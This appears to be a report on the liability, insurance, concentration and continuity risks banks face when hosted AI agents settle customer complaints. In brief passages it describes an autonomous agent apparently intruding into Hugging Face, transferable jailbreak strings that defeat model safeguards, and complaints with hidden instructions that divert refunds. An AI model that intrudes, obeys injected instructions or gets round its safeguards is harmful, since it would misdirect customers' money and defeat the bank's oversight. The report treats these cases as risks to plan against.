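| Wrong refunds until 03:30 | €15,000 | Nothing | €15,000 | Nothing |
| Wrong refunds after 03:30 | €55,000 | Nothing | Nothing | €55,000 |
| Overtime | €35,000 | Nothing | €17,500 | €17,500 |
| Investigators and lawyers | €30,000 | Nothing | €15,000 | €15,000 |
| Letters and compensation | €15,000 | Nothing | €7,500 | €7,500 |
| **Total** | **€150,000** | **About €290 in returned fees** | **€55,000** | **€95,000** |

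The bank still bears most of the loss under the better contract, which is fair because an employee who read the alarm at 03:00 could have prevented nearly €60,000 of wrong refunds. But the contract also gives the vendor a reason to be careful about editing instructions at 02:00.

A small bank with 20 complaints a day would pay the same vendor only €3,650 a year. The cap matters here because the bank could recover no more than that, even if the vendor admitted a breach. The small bank should ask for a fixed minimum, such as €100,000, instead of a multiple of its fees. It should also ask for proof of insurance, because the vendor may be unable to pay if it owes the same compensation to dozens of customers at once and its contract with the model developer limits what it can recover.

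### Should the firm or the provider pay?

The first argument for making the firm pay is that it controls how the agent is used. The bank chose to let software issue refunds, set the limit at €500 and saved the wages of about 100 people. It knows what a wrong refund costs, whereas a model developer may not know that its model handles refunds. If providers had to cover every loss, banks would have less reason to set low limits and read their alarms, and providers would raise prices for all customers, careful or careless.

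The case for making the provider bear the loss instead is that only the provider can find and repair the fault. The bank can't inspect the model, may not learn of a change until after it is made and has to ask the provider for the evidence. A provider that bears none of the loss has less reason to test its updates. It can also fix an error once for all its customers, while each customer can only build its own defences. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that the leading AI developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, though companies that host or deploy a model may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

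Courts haven't settled who bears the loss. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability, under which a company pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. Claimants would then have to prove negligence, which is difficult while nobody agrees on what precautions are reasonable. Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026) predicts that responsibility will stay with the organisations that develop, deploy or control a system. That rules out blaming the software, but it leaves open how those organisations should divide the loss.

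In 2024, a federal court in California let a discrimination claim continue against Workday, whose software screens job applicants, on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The court did not decide whether Workday had discriminated. A vendor whose software decides complaints for a bank is in a comparable position, and might not escape claims simply because the bank is its customer. California has also passed Assembly Bill 316, which stops companies that developed or used an AI system from arguing that the technology itself was to blame. According to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, they can still argue that their conduct didn't cause the injury or that others share responsibility.

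Laws against hacking are unlikely to help a bank recover its money. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask in *AI Gone Rogue* whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, could apply when the intruder is an autonomous agent. Mondaq points out that the law requires intent and that nobody at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face, so a negligence claim may fit better. Hugging Face's chief executive says he has no plans to sue. In Britain, the law firm Mishcon de Reya says the Computer Misuse Act 1990 may not cover someone who carelessly releases a harmful system.

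These laws fit a hosted agent even less well, because the bank gave it access. On 5 August 2026, a US appeals court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to succeed with a claim that the AI company Perplexity had broken the Act by sending agents into customers' private Amazon accounts on the customers' behalf. Before the ruling, PYMNTS had described a theory under which such agents needed the platform's permission as well as the customer's. The bank is both the platform and the party that authorised the complaints agent's access, so a dispute over wrong refunds will almost certainly depend on the contract.

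The best way to divide losses is by who controlled the cause. The bank should pay customers immediately and settle with the vendor later, since a customer who is owed €120 shouldn't have to wait for two companies to resolve a dispute. The vendor should then reimburse the bank for losses from things that only the vendor controls, such as unannounced changes, credentials stolen from its vault and known faults it didn't disclose. The bank should bear losses that its own limits, approvals or alarms should have prevented. Because the vendor holds much of the evidence and could otherwise benefit from losing it, the contract should also state that if the vendor can't produce the records for a disputed case, the parties will presume the vendor was at fault.

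### What insurance covers

The usual insurance policies don't cover the bank's share of the loss from the wrong refunds. Crime insurance covers theft and fraud, but nobody stole anything. Cyber insurance usually requires a security failure or an outage, but the agent followed its instructions. Professional liability insurance covers claims by customers, but customers who received too much money are unlikely to sue. In any case, a large bank's deductible, the part of each loss that it pays itself, may well exceed €150,000.

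Insurers have also begun to exclude AI explicitly. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional services. It would exclude claims arising from almost any use of AI. A few specialist insurers instead sell cover for AI that performs badly.

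After the Hugging Face breach, Clyde & Co asked whether insurers would treat an intrusion by an AI model as an ordinary cyber event. The law firm Vorys advises companies to look for gaps in their cyber, professional liability and directors' policies. Before the agent goes live, the bank can check for gaps by giving its insurers three written scenarios: a thief uses a token from the vendor's vault, a complaint with hidden instructions diverts refunds, and the agent misreads a rule all night. It should get written answers on which policy would pay in each case. It should also check how soon each policy requires notice of an incident, because employees working to a supervisor's four-hour deadline can easily forget to call the insurer.

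## When many firms depend on the same provider

The vendor's edit at 02:00 cost the example bank €150,000. If the vendor had made the same edit for four banks, it would have owed them €220,000 in total under the negotiated terms, and four duty managers would have been calling the same night engineer. Supervisors use the term "concentration risk" for the risk of depending on one or a few providers. A bank can reduce its own dependence, but it has little influence over how many other banks choose the same provider.

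### A firm's own concentration and the sector's

Suppose the example bank buys its complaints agent, its fraud-alert tool and its staff's writing assistant from three vendors, and all three use the same developer's model. If the model stops, the bank loses all three services. DORA requires a bank to check for this kind of dependence before it signs a contract for a critical function. The bank must consider whether the provider is hard to replace, and whether the bank already relies on that provider, or on closely connected ones, for other critical functions. If it finds the risk too high, it can choose a vendor that uses a different model.

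The sector's concentration is harder to deal with, because a plan that works for one bank may fail when many banks need it on the same day. A bank that receives 200 complaints a day would need about ten people to settle them by hand, and it might sensibly plan to hire them from a staffing agency if its agent stopped. If 50 such banks have the same plan and use the same vendor, an outage at that vendor would leave them looking for 500 people on the same morning.

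Banks cannot see one another's registers, so none of them would know about this problem in advance. They also have little reason to pay for a less popular vendor just to make the sector safer. Supervisors can compare the registers, and the Basel Committee asks them to look for systemic risk from shared providers.

Firms can share a risk just by relying on the same AI technology, even if they use it for different things, according to European Central Bank research published in November and reported in EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). One faulty model update could affect complaints handling at one bank and credit scoring at another.

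### Why counting vendors misleads

Suppose ten banks of equal size use five agent vendors. One vendor serves four banks, two serve two each, and two serve one each. With five competing vendors, the market looks reasonably diverse.

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of the vendors' shares. It equals 1 if all ten banks use the same vendor and 0.1 if each has its own. For the five vendors, it is 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.26.

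But the vendors use models built by other companies. Suppose the vendors with four, two and one banks rely on one model developer, and the other two vendors rely on another. Seven banks then depend on the first developer and three on the second, so the index is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. If both developers rent computers from the same cloud company, the index for cloud hosting is 1. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same concentration.

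| Type of supplier | Banks per supplier | Index | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent vendor | 4, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 0.26 | 3.8 |
| Model developer | 7, 3 | 0.58 | 1.7 |
| Cloud host | 10 | 1 | 1 |

The index also depends on whether it counts banks or complaints. Suppose one of the three banks that rely on the second developer handles 2,000 complaints a day, and each of the other nine banks handles 200. The second developer then supports 2,400 of the 3,800 daily complaints, or 63%. Measured by complaints, the index is 0.53, which is close to the earlier figure, but the developer with fewer banks is now the more important one. A supervisor should therefore calculate the index both ways.

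A supervisor can do these sums only if the registers list the model developers. Banks have to record the key suppliers behind a critical service, but a bank that classifies its agent as not critical may list only the vendor. The registers could therefore fail to show that many small banks depend on one developer.

### Shared outages, and why a second provider may not help

A bank that worries about outages might sign up with a second provider. Suppose each provider is unavailable 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both will be down together for only about 13 minutes a year.

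Now suppose both providers run on the same cloud, which is down 0.1% of the time. Each provider is still unavailable 0.5% of the time, but a fifth of that downtime comes from cloud outages, which affect both at once.

```
independent:   0.005 × 0.005          = 0.000025   13 minutes a year
shared cloud:  0.001 + 0.004 × 0.004  ≈ 0.001016   8.9 hours a year
```

The second provider is still useful, since it reduces the time without any service from 44 hours to nearly nine. But a bank that expected 13 minutes will be without an agent for about 40 times as long as it planned. It could not have learned this from the providers' availability figures, which are both 99.5%. It should ask each provider for the dates and causes of its past outages and check whether any coincide.

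Outages have spread this way. On 20 October 2025, a fault in AWS's Virginia region disrupted online services around the world, including those of British banks such as Lloyds and Halifax. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of many websites, caused trouble for users of both OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A firm that kept one as a backup for the other could have lost both chat services at once.

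Firms can also depend on the same power grid or payment system, not only on the same technology company. When the power failed across Spain and Portugal in April 2025, major banks' data centres kept running on their own generators, according to the European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026). But internet outages kept many customers from reaching the banks' apps and websites, and payment terminals in shops lost power or connectivity. Two months earlier, a storage component had failed in the Eurosystem's payment infrastructure, which banks use to settle payments with one another. Nobody had seen this fault before in similar systems anywhere in the world. The main payment system was unavailable for about ten hours, and some salaries and pensions arrived late.

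A second provider also needs spare capacity. If the ten banks each handle 2,000 complaints a day and the first developer fails, seven banks will try to send 14,000 complaints a day to the second developer, which normally handles 6,000 for the other three. Its workload from the ten banks would more than triple within minutes. It might have to limit or refuse requests, so the outage could also slow the three banks that had never used the failed developer. A bank that relies on a second provider should reserve the capacity it needs in its contract.

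### Shared breaches of stored credentials

If a vendor stores credentials for many banks, an attacker who breaches it can steal them all. The attacker in the Salesloft Drift case reached hundreds of companies' data this way. In November 2025, Salesforce detected unusual activity and revoked the tokens of apps from Gainsight, another smaller software company that Salesforce customers had trusted with access to their data. Google said that more than 200 Salesforce accounts might be affected.

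Suppose a thief steals refund tokens for four banks from the complaints vendor's vault. Each bank has the rolling cap of €25,000 an hour, tokens that last an hour, and an alarm that staff notice within 30 minutes. Each bank then loses up to €50,000, so the thief gets up to €200,000. The caps work as well for four banks as for one because each bank enforces its own.

Help with recovery is harder to share. All four banks have to cut off the agent at the same time, which leaves 8,000 complaints a day, enough work for 400 people. They all need answers from the vendor's security staff, and perhaps from the same few outside investigators. The vendor may serve its largest customer first, so the contract should guarantee a response time that does not depend on how many other customers are affected.

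The banks can still help one another, though. If one of them spots a read that matches no complaint, its warning could spare the other three banks hours of exposure. DORA allows financial firms to share information about cyber threats within trusted groups. The vendor's contract should also require it to tell every customer as soon as one reports a suspected theft, without naming the customer that reported it. Without this requirement, the vendor might keep quiet in the hope that the report is a false alarm.

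About one in five cyber incidents affecting euro area banks began at a third-party provider, according to ECB findings reported in EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026).

### The same error at every bank

An outage is obvious within minutes, but the same mistake by several banks' agents can take longer to notice because the agents keep running and each bank sees only its own cases.

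Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) to measure how often they make mistakes together, using two public leaderboards and a job-application screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random from three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time.

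Models from the same developer tended to make similar errors. More worryingly, larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) similarly found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. It also found that a model acting as a judge favoured models that resembled itself.

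The Herfindahl index of 0.58 could therefore understate the problem, because it treats the two developers as separate. But neither study tested payment complaints, and both used models that are now old. Banks also give their agents different instructions and refund policies, so the agents' errors should be less alike than those of bare models answering identical questions.

Agents at different firms can also share weaknesses. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou and colleagues (2023) used openly available models to find strings of text that defeated the models' safeguards, then tried them on commercial models. The strings often worked on OpenAI's and Google's models, but very rarely on Anthropic's Claude 2. A fraudster who finds wording that fools one bank's complaints agent can try it on every other bank's agent the same afternoon, at almost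 no cost.

A bank can measure how much two models' errors overlap on its own work. Suppose its agent gets 25 of the 3,000 old complaints wrong, and a second developer's model gets 30 wrong. If their errors were independent, both would fail on the same complaint only about once in every four such tests (25 × 30 ÷ 3,000 = 0.25). If both get the same ten complaints wrong, their errors are strongly correlated, and the second model would catch at most 15 of the agent's 25 errors when used as a checker. That may still justify its cost, but the bank should keep its fixed rules and human reviews for the rest.

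Incident reports may not reveal a shared error. Suppose a model update causes the agents at the seven banks that use the first developer to wrongly refuse 2% of complaints. Each bank makes 40 wrong decisions a day, well below DORA's threshold of 10% of daily transactions, and loses no money by refusing refunds. Probably none of the seven would have to file a report, even though together they would wrongly refuse nearly 2,000 customers a week.

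An ombudsman who handles appeals against several banks might spot the pattern first. Supervisors could find it sooner by having every bank run the same few hundred invented complaints through its agent each quarter. Errors at all seven banks would suggest a problem with the model, while an error at only one would suggest a problem with that bank's instructions. The test would cost little, but no bank could run it alone.

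### How dependent financial firms already are

The European Supervisory Authorities, the EU's agencies for banking, insurance and securities markets, counted 3,383 major technology incidents at financial firms in 2025, the first year of reporting under DORA. They attributed 29% of these, or about 980, to failures at third parties. The count excludes about 15% of the incidents that firms had initially reported, because no final report had arrived by early February 2026.

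The third parties behind the 980 reports include other financial firms and infrastructure operators, such as the Eurosystem's payment services, as well as technology suppliers. The number of separate failures must also be lower than 980, perhaps much lower, because every affected firm files its own report. Many small banks share the same core systems, so the European Supervisory Authorities note that a single failure can produce dozens of reports. Getting that many reports from one failure is itself a sign of concentration.

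The damage was usually limited. Almost 60% of the incidents affected fewer than 1,000 clients, if any, and only 30 affected more than a million transactions. About 8% affected more than ten countries. The authorities suggest that firms' quick detection and response helped contain the harm, but they acknowledge that much of the cost data was missing or unreliable.

These statistics cannot show how many incidents involved AI. Firms choose from broad causes, such as system failure, process failure and human error. An agent's misreading of a refund rule could fit more than one. The authorities plan to link incident reports with firms' registers, which should at least show which major suppliers were involved.

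The ECB has described euro area banks' dependence on shared providers more clearly than it has measured it in public. In a speech, ECB Banking Supervision (2025) warned that banks rely on a handful of cloud companies, in some cases for critical functions that are difficult or impossible to replace. The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says that "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" increases operational risk for companies and public authorities.

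The best survey figures on AI suppliers come from a November 2024 report by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). It found that a third of financial firms' uses of AI came from third parties, up from 17% in 2022. The three most common suppliers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers, so models were less concentrated than cloud services. The figures are two years old and predate most hosted agents, so these shares may have changed a great deal.

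The EU's financial sector also depends on AI providers based outside the EU. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, reported in July that all but one of the leading AI providers the sector uses are headquartered elsewhere (*Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective*, 2026).

### Direct oversight of critical third parties

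Authorities have responded to concentration by directly supervising some providers, which they designate as critical third parties.

In the EU, the European Supervisory Authorities decide which providers to designate as critical. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes the process. The authorities collect firms' registers, then assess each provider's systemic importance, its role in critical or important functions and how easily firms could replace it. A provider that meets the criteria may object before the decision becomes final.

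DORA requires the authorities to count indirect reliance through subcontractors as well as direct contracts. A model developer with few bank contracts might therefore still qualify as a critical provider because dozens of agent vendors use its model.

The authorities designated 19 providers on 18 November 2025. The Stack groups most of them into cloud companies such as AWS, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, consultancies such as Accenture and Capgemini, data-centre operators such as Equinix, and software firms such as SAP. The list also includes the financial data companies Bloomberg and LSEG.

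One of the three authorities acts as lead overseer for each provider. It can demand information, carry out inspections and issue recommendations. A provider that refuses to cooperate with an information request or inspection can face a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with annual turnover of €36.5 billion, the penalty could reach €1 million a day.

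In the UK, the Treasury designates critical third parties, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA share the oversight. The first four designations took effect in July 2026 and covered companies in the Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle groups. In November, the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). Oversight applies only to specific systemic services. Five of the nine corporate groups also appear on the EU's list, and the European and British authorities agreed in January 2026 to cooperate on oversight.

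The US has no comparable designation. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, federal banking agencies may regulate and examine certain work that another company performs for a bank, as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The Act covers bookkeeping, preparing statements, and other clerical or similar functions. Examiners have used these powers to examine large technology companies, and a Federal Reserve team visited an Amazon data centre in Virginia in 2019.

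A vendor whose agent settles complaints is probably doing clerical work for the bank, so the Act should cover it. It is less clear whether the Act also covers the developer of the vendor's model, because the developer has no contract with the bank and supplies only part of what the vendor needs to do the work.

| | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the providers | European Supervisory Authorities | Treasury | Banking agencies choose whom to examine |
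| Providers designated by early December 2026 | 19 | 9 | No designation |
| What the oversight covers | How the provider manages technology risk | Specific systemic services | Certain work performed for banks |
| Specialist AI developers designated | None | None | Not applicable |

### Will AI developers join the lists?

Neither the EU nor the UK has designated a specialist AI developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The distinction depends partly on corporate structure, since Google also develops leading models and its cloud business is on both lists. A bank that uses Google's models through Google Cloud therefore depends on a designated provider, while one that buys the same kind of service directly from OpenAI does not.

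This may change. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that EU officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the three authorities' joint oversight under DORA, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining the framework. The officials announced no designation and no timetable. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) likewise reports that DORA "could eventually reach" these companies. Business Quarter paraphrases Andries without quoting him, so a bank should treat his remarks as a sign of where oversight may be heading, not as a commitment.

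The companies' interest is understandable. DORA lets a provider that is not on the list apply for designation, and a developer might prefer dealing with one overseer over handling audit requests from hundreds of banks. It could also use the oversight to attract customers.

Supervisors already have some indirect influence over AI developers. In a joint statement of 31 July 2026, the European Supervisory Authorities set out how financial firms should manage risks from the most advanced models. Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026) predicts that DORA will keep shaping the checks and contract terms that firms impose on their AI suppliers. The authorities have also begun asking some designated providers how they assess and reduce these risks, according to Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons. They can ask AWS, for example, about the outside models it offers, but AWS may know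 little about how the developers built them.

### What designation would add

The case for designating the main AI developers is strong. An overseer can get information that no single bank has the bargaining power to demand, including which vendors use a model, which clouds it runs on and how the developer tests its updates. Small banks, which have the least bargaining power, would benefit most. Under DORA, national supervisors also tell banks about the risks the overseer has identified.

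The overseer could also recommend measures that protect the whole sector. For example, it could ask a developer to release each update to a few customers first, so that a faulty model would reach one of the seven banks before the other six. However carefully a bank tests a new version, it cannot control when its competitors switch.

Designation would still leave the overseer with limited power. A provider can reject a recommendation if it explains why, and the daily penalties apply only to a failure to cooperate with the overseer's requests and inspections. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to suspend or end their use of the provider. But if seven banks depend on one developer, that order would leave 14,000 complaints a day without an agent. The threat becomes harder to carry out as the provider becomes more important. Leitner, Singh and colleagues at the ECB warned in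 *The rise of artificial intelligence* (2024) that concentration among AI suppliers could make some of them too big to fail.

Enforcement is even harder when the provider is outside the EU. WatersTechnology's *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* reports doubts among financial firms' risk managers about how much power EU regulators have over foreign technology companies. To address this, DORA lets EU firms use a designated provider from outside the EU only if the provider sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months. But the subsidiary may be a sales office, while the engineers and the models are in California. The overseer can inspect premises outside the EU only if the provider consents and that country's authorities do not object. An EU overseer also could not have stopped the US government from forcing Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026.

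The lists are also incomplete. CeFPro Connect, a risk-management publication, reports that observers noticed some widely used vendors missing from the EU's first list even though they appeared to meet the criteria. Regulators reach companies further down the supply chain mainly by checking how designated providers manage their subcontractors. A specialist complaints vendor with 40 bank customers might never be large enough to be designated, although its failure would seriously affect all 40.

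Perhaps the greatest danger is that banks will relax their own checks. CeFPro Connect expects providers to argue that regulators' examinations should reassure customers somewhat. Designation could increase concentration if banks treat it as an endorsement and move their business to the providers on the list. The EU and UK regimes both leave a firm responsible for managing its own suppliers, but a busy procurement team may assume that authorities have approved any provider they oversee.

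A bank could sensibly relax some of its checks, for example by skipping visits to data centres that the overseer has just inspected. It could use the time it saves for work the overseer will not do, such as running more old complaints through its agent, checking its own refund limits and comparing its agent's errors with those of a second model.

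## Keeping the service running and ending the arrangement

A provider's models can suddenly become unavailable even when the provider is under official oversight. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone and restored them on 1 July. A bank needs a plan for a sudden loss like this as well as for an exit it chooses.

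### What customers lost in June 2026

Fable 5 had been on general sale for three days. Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was available only to a few trusted cybersecurity partners. The government's letter arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time, or 23:21 in Frankfurt, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers.

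Customers had almost no notice. IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) dates Anthropic's status notice to 02:50 on Saturday, Frankfurt time. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that the Commerce Department can impose an export licence requirement immediately by writing to a company, without the usual public consultation.

Anthropic's other models stayed available, and many customers fell back on an older one, Claude Opus 4.8. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) reports that running sessions failed and new requests went to Opus 4.8 without notice. Software that requested Fable 5 by name through Anthropic's developer interface got an error, according to Claude Marketplaces. For the complaints agent, an error would be safer, because an automatic fallback could put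 an untested model in charge of refunds. The research firm Gartner advised companies to choose a fallback based on each task's risk, and to pause work that could not tolerate lower quality or changed safety behaviour.

Fable 5 returned with a new safety filter that blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding and passed them to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A bank should therefore test a restored model as it would any new version. It should also check which model its agents are using. *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* (2026), from the software company Cosmic, warned customers that workflows rerouted to Opus 4.8 would stay there until somebody switched them back.

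The damage was limited because the models were new. A bank that tries each update on 5% of its complaints first would have lost little. The same order against a model that banks had used for a year would have been much worse. Banks cannot easily predict which models are at risk, because, as *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out, the US government had still not published its framework for reviewing models before release. An EU bank is also more exposed than an American one. Some US organisations regained Mythos 5 after 26 June, before foreign customers did, and HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on nationality. A future order might therefore cut off only foreigners.

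### Choosing a fallback

Banks often cannot replace a supplier easily. The ECB's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025) reports that, at the end of 2023, 82% of the critical functions banks had outsourced to external companies were difficult or impossible to substitute. The ECB's slides (2025) classed 73.7% as difficult and 8.6% as impossible. The combined share was 79.7% a year earlier, but an earlier ECB analysis (2024) gave a much lower figure for "impossible", so the small increase may mean little.

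These figures predate most hosted agents. A complaints agent may be easier to replace than a core banking system, because its instructions are ordinary text and another vendor's agent can use the same tools. But in March 2026, the ECB (2026) said some banks were behind on renegotiating contracts with third parties and planning for business continuity.

The example bank has four possible fallbacks. The costs below are based on assumptions, not market prices. These assumptions include €35 an hour for staff and 12 minutes per complaint instead of the usual 15, because employees would use standard letters in an emergency.

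| Fallback | Cost | Delay if ready | Delay if not | What to retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model at the same provider | €1,500 per test run, then about the usual fees | Minutes | Several days | Old complaints, attacks, output format |
| Second provider | €60,000 a year to reserve capacity, plus a fee per case | About an hour | Months | The whole agent, including its tools, limits and logs |
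| Agent the bank runs itself | €400,000 a year for engineers and servers | About an hour | Months | The whole agent, plus the bank's own servers under full load |
| Staff | €7 a case, or €14,000 a day for all cases | Next morning | Weeks | Employees' accounts and knowledge of current refund rules |

The easiest fallback is another model from the same provider, and it works well when only one model fails. On 16 July, a fault upstream of GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, caused errors in Fable 5 for four and a half hours. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) says users could avoid the problem by choosing another model. But on 3 September, three of Anthropic's models had elevated errors at the same time for nearly three hours, according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). The fallback can also fail when customers need it. IsDown (2026)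 lists errors on Opus 4.8 starting 73 minutes after the June suspension notice, though it gives no cause.

A second provider protects against more kinds of failure, as long as the two do not share a cloud host or other supplier that could take both down. If both providers are American, the second might not protect an EU bank from American export policy. HSF Kramer cites reports that US officials asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 in June. Instructions written for one model also may not work as well with another. The bank could send the second provider 10% of its complaints all year to find such problems before an emergency, but that provider would still have to handle ten times as many cases when the first one failed.

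If the bank ran a downloaded model on its own computers, it would not depend on anyone else to keep a service running. Lawfare reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model that any company can download and run, the day after the June order. But some supervisors are already asking banks about Chinese-developed technology. The bank would also need engineers on call at night, and under these assumptions the fallback would cost more than the €365,000 a year the bank pays the vendor for the main service.

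The example bank should keep a tested second model at its current provider for short faults and pay to reserve a second provider for longer ones. Settling every complaint by hand for 19 days would cost €266,000, so the reserve, at €60,000 a year, would pay for itself if it prevented one such loss every four years. The bank would still need trained staff for the hours before the second provider took over, and in case both providers failed.

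### How quickly a backlog grows

At 12 minutes each, 2,000 complaints a day take 400 hours, which is a full day's work for 50 people. If the bank can put only 15 trained people on duty each day, and each settles 40 cases in eight hours, together they settle 600.

```
backlog = days × (new cases − people × 40)
        = 19 × (2,000 − 15 × 40)
        = 26,600
```

The bank set its tolerance for disruption at one business day for reports of unauthorised payments and five for other complaints. Suppose 400 of the daily complaints concern unauthorised payments. If employees handle these first, they can stay within the one-day limit, but they will have time for only 200 of the 1,600 other complaints that arrive each day.

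If the loss had begun on the night of 12 June, the five-day limit would have passed on Friday 19 June. By that evening, employees would have settled 1,400 of the 1,600 other complaints from the first day, and the remaining 200 would be late. The model would not return for another 12 days. To keep every complaint within its limit for the whole period, the bank would need about 36 people on duty each day. If it can't find them, it needs a faster fallback, because raising the tolerance would not help the customers.

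The backlog would also outlast the interruption. If the agent returned at its old pace and the 15 people stayed on, they would need 44 days to clear it. The agent could probably work faster, but the bank's refund system limits it to €200,000 in refunds a day. At an average of €60 a case, that covers about 3,300 cases a day, so clearing the backlog would take two weeks. The bank should decide in advance who may raise that limit, since a manager facing 26,600 angry customers may be tempted to remove it.

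### The danger of switching in the middle of a case

Suppose the bank pays a €120 refund just as the agent's provider fails. The second provider's agent then opens the complaint, finds no closing note and requests another €120. The unique key on each refund would stop the first agent from paying twice, but the second agent may create a new key. The bank should generate the key itself, for example from the complaint number and the disputed payment, so that every agent or employee who handles the case uses the same one.

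In *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested what happens when software switches suppliers after a fault. They built the Open Process Control Plane (OPCP), which sits between an agent and the services that carry out its requests. They ran 2,400 scripted episodes with simulated suppliers, testing 50 variations of each of 12 kinds of situation under four error-handling policies.

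The experiment did not test a language model. Its suppliers carried out actions, as a payment processor would, so the results do not show how well an agent would work after a change of model.

When the first supplier had acted but its reply was lost, retrying with another supplier duplicated the action in all 50 variations. The same happened when the first supplier's reply was invalid. OPCP recorded the outcome as unknown and did not try another supplier, so it caused no duplicates in these cases.

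This caution causes delays. When the first supplier timed out before doing anything, OPCP completed none of the 50 requests immediately, while retrying with another supplier completed all of them safely. The software can't tell from a timeout whether the supplier has acted. Returning to the original supplier is safe only if that supplier recognises repeated requests. When the simulated supplier did not, OPCP also produced duplicates in all 50 variations.

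In a separate test, Waghmare and Sufi stopped the software partway through a request and restarted it, with some protections deliberately missing. All 60 runs ended with a success message, but 25 had carried out the action twice. A bank should therefore check its own payment records after a switch, whatever the agent reports. The bank does not need OPCP to do this, since the researchers built the same cautious policy from standard parts and it matched OPCP under every fault they tested.

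Being careful with the complaints agent takes little work. If each case takes two minutes, only about three are open at any moment. The bank can close its gateway, find the requests in its log that have no response, and look up each one in the refund system. An employee can then finish those cases by hand before the replacement agent starts. The same method works if the provider has been failing intermittently for hours, though there may be more cases to check.

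### A planned exit, step by step

For planned exits, the Basel Committee asks banks to consider transition periods, budgets and who will coordinate the work. For critical services, it also asks for a process for transferring data and other assets. DORA requires contracts for critical functions to include an adequate transition period, during which the provider keeps the service running while the bank moves to a replacement.

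Suppose the bank has chosen a new vendor and completed its checks. Its contract with the old vendor allows six months for the transition.

| Step | Timing | Proof that it is complete |
|---|---|---|
| Give notice | Day 0 | The old vendor confirms the end date and its transition duties |
| Export prompts, configurations and logs | Days 1 to 15 | Someone outside the vendor can open and use every file |
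| Run both agents in parallel | Days 16 to 120 | The new agent passes its tests and handles all complaints |
| Revoke every credential | Day 121 | A test call with each old credential fails |
| Obtain proof of deletion | Days 122 to 160 | The vendor and its nth parties sign dated statements |
| Keep access to audit trails | Three years after the exit | The bank can reconstruct an old case without the vendor's software |

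**Notice.** The six months' notice should also apply if the vendor ends the contract or plans to retire the model the agent uses. Otherwise the bank may have much less time. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of Opus 4.6 (fast)* (2026) gave Copilot users 11 days' notice of one model's retirement. In July, GitHub (2026) gave about a month's notice for six others. That may be enough for a programmer who can pick another model from a menu, but it is too short for a bank that has to retest an agent with access to money.

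**Export.** The contract should let the bank copy the agent's instructions and use them with another vendor, because the current vendor wrote them and may claim to own them. The bank also needs the definitions of the agent's tools, the history of its settings, the logs and a list of open cases. The bank's most useful asset is probably its own set of 3,000 old complaints with known correct answers. A new vendor can rewrite the instructions for a different model, but without those complaints neither it nor the bank could easily tell whether the new version works.

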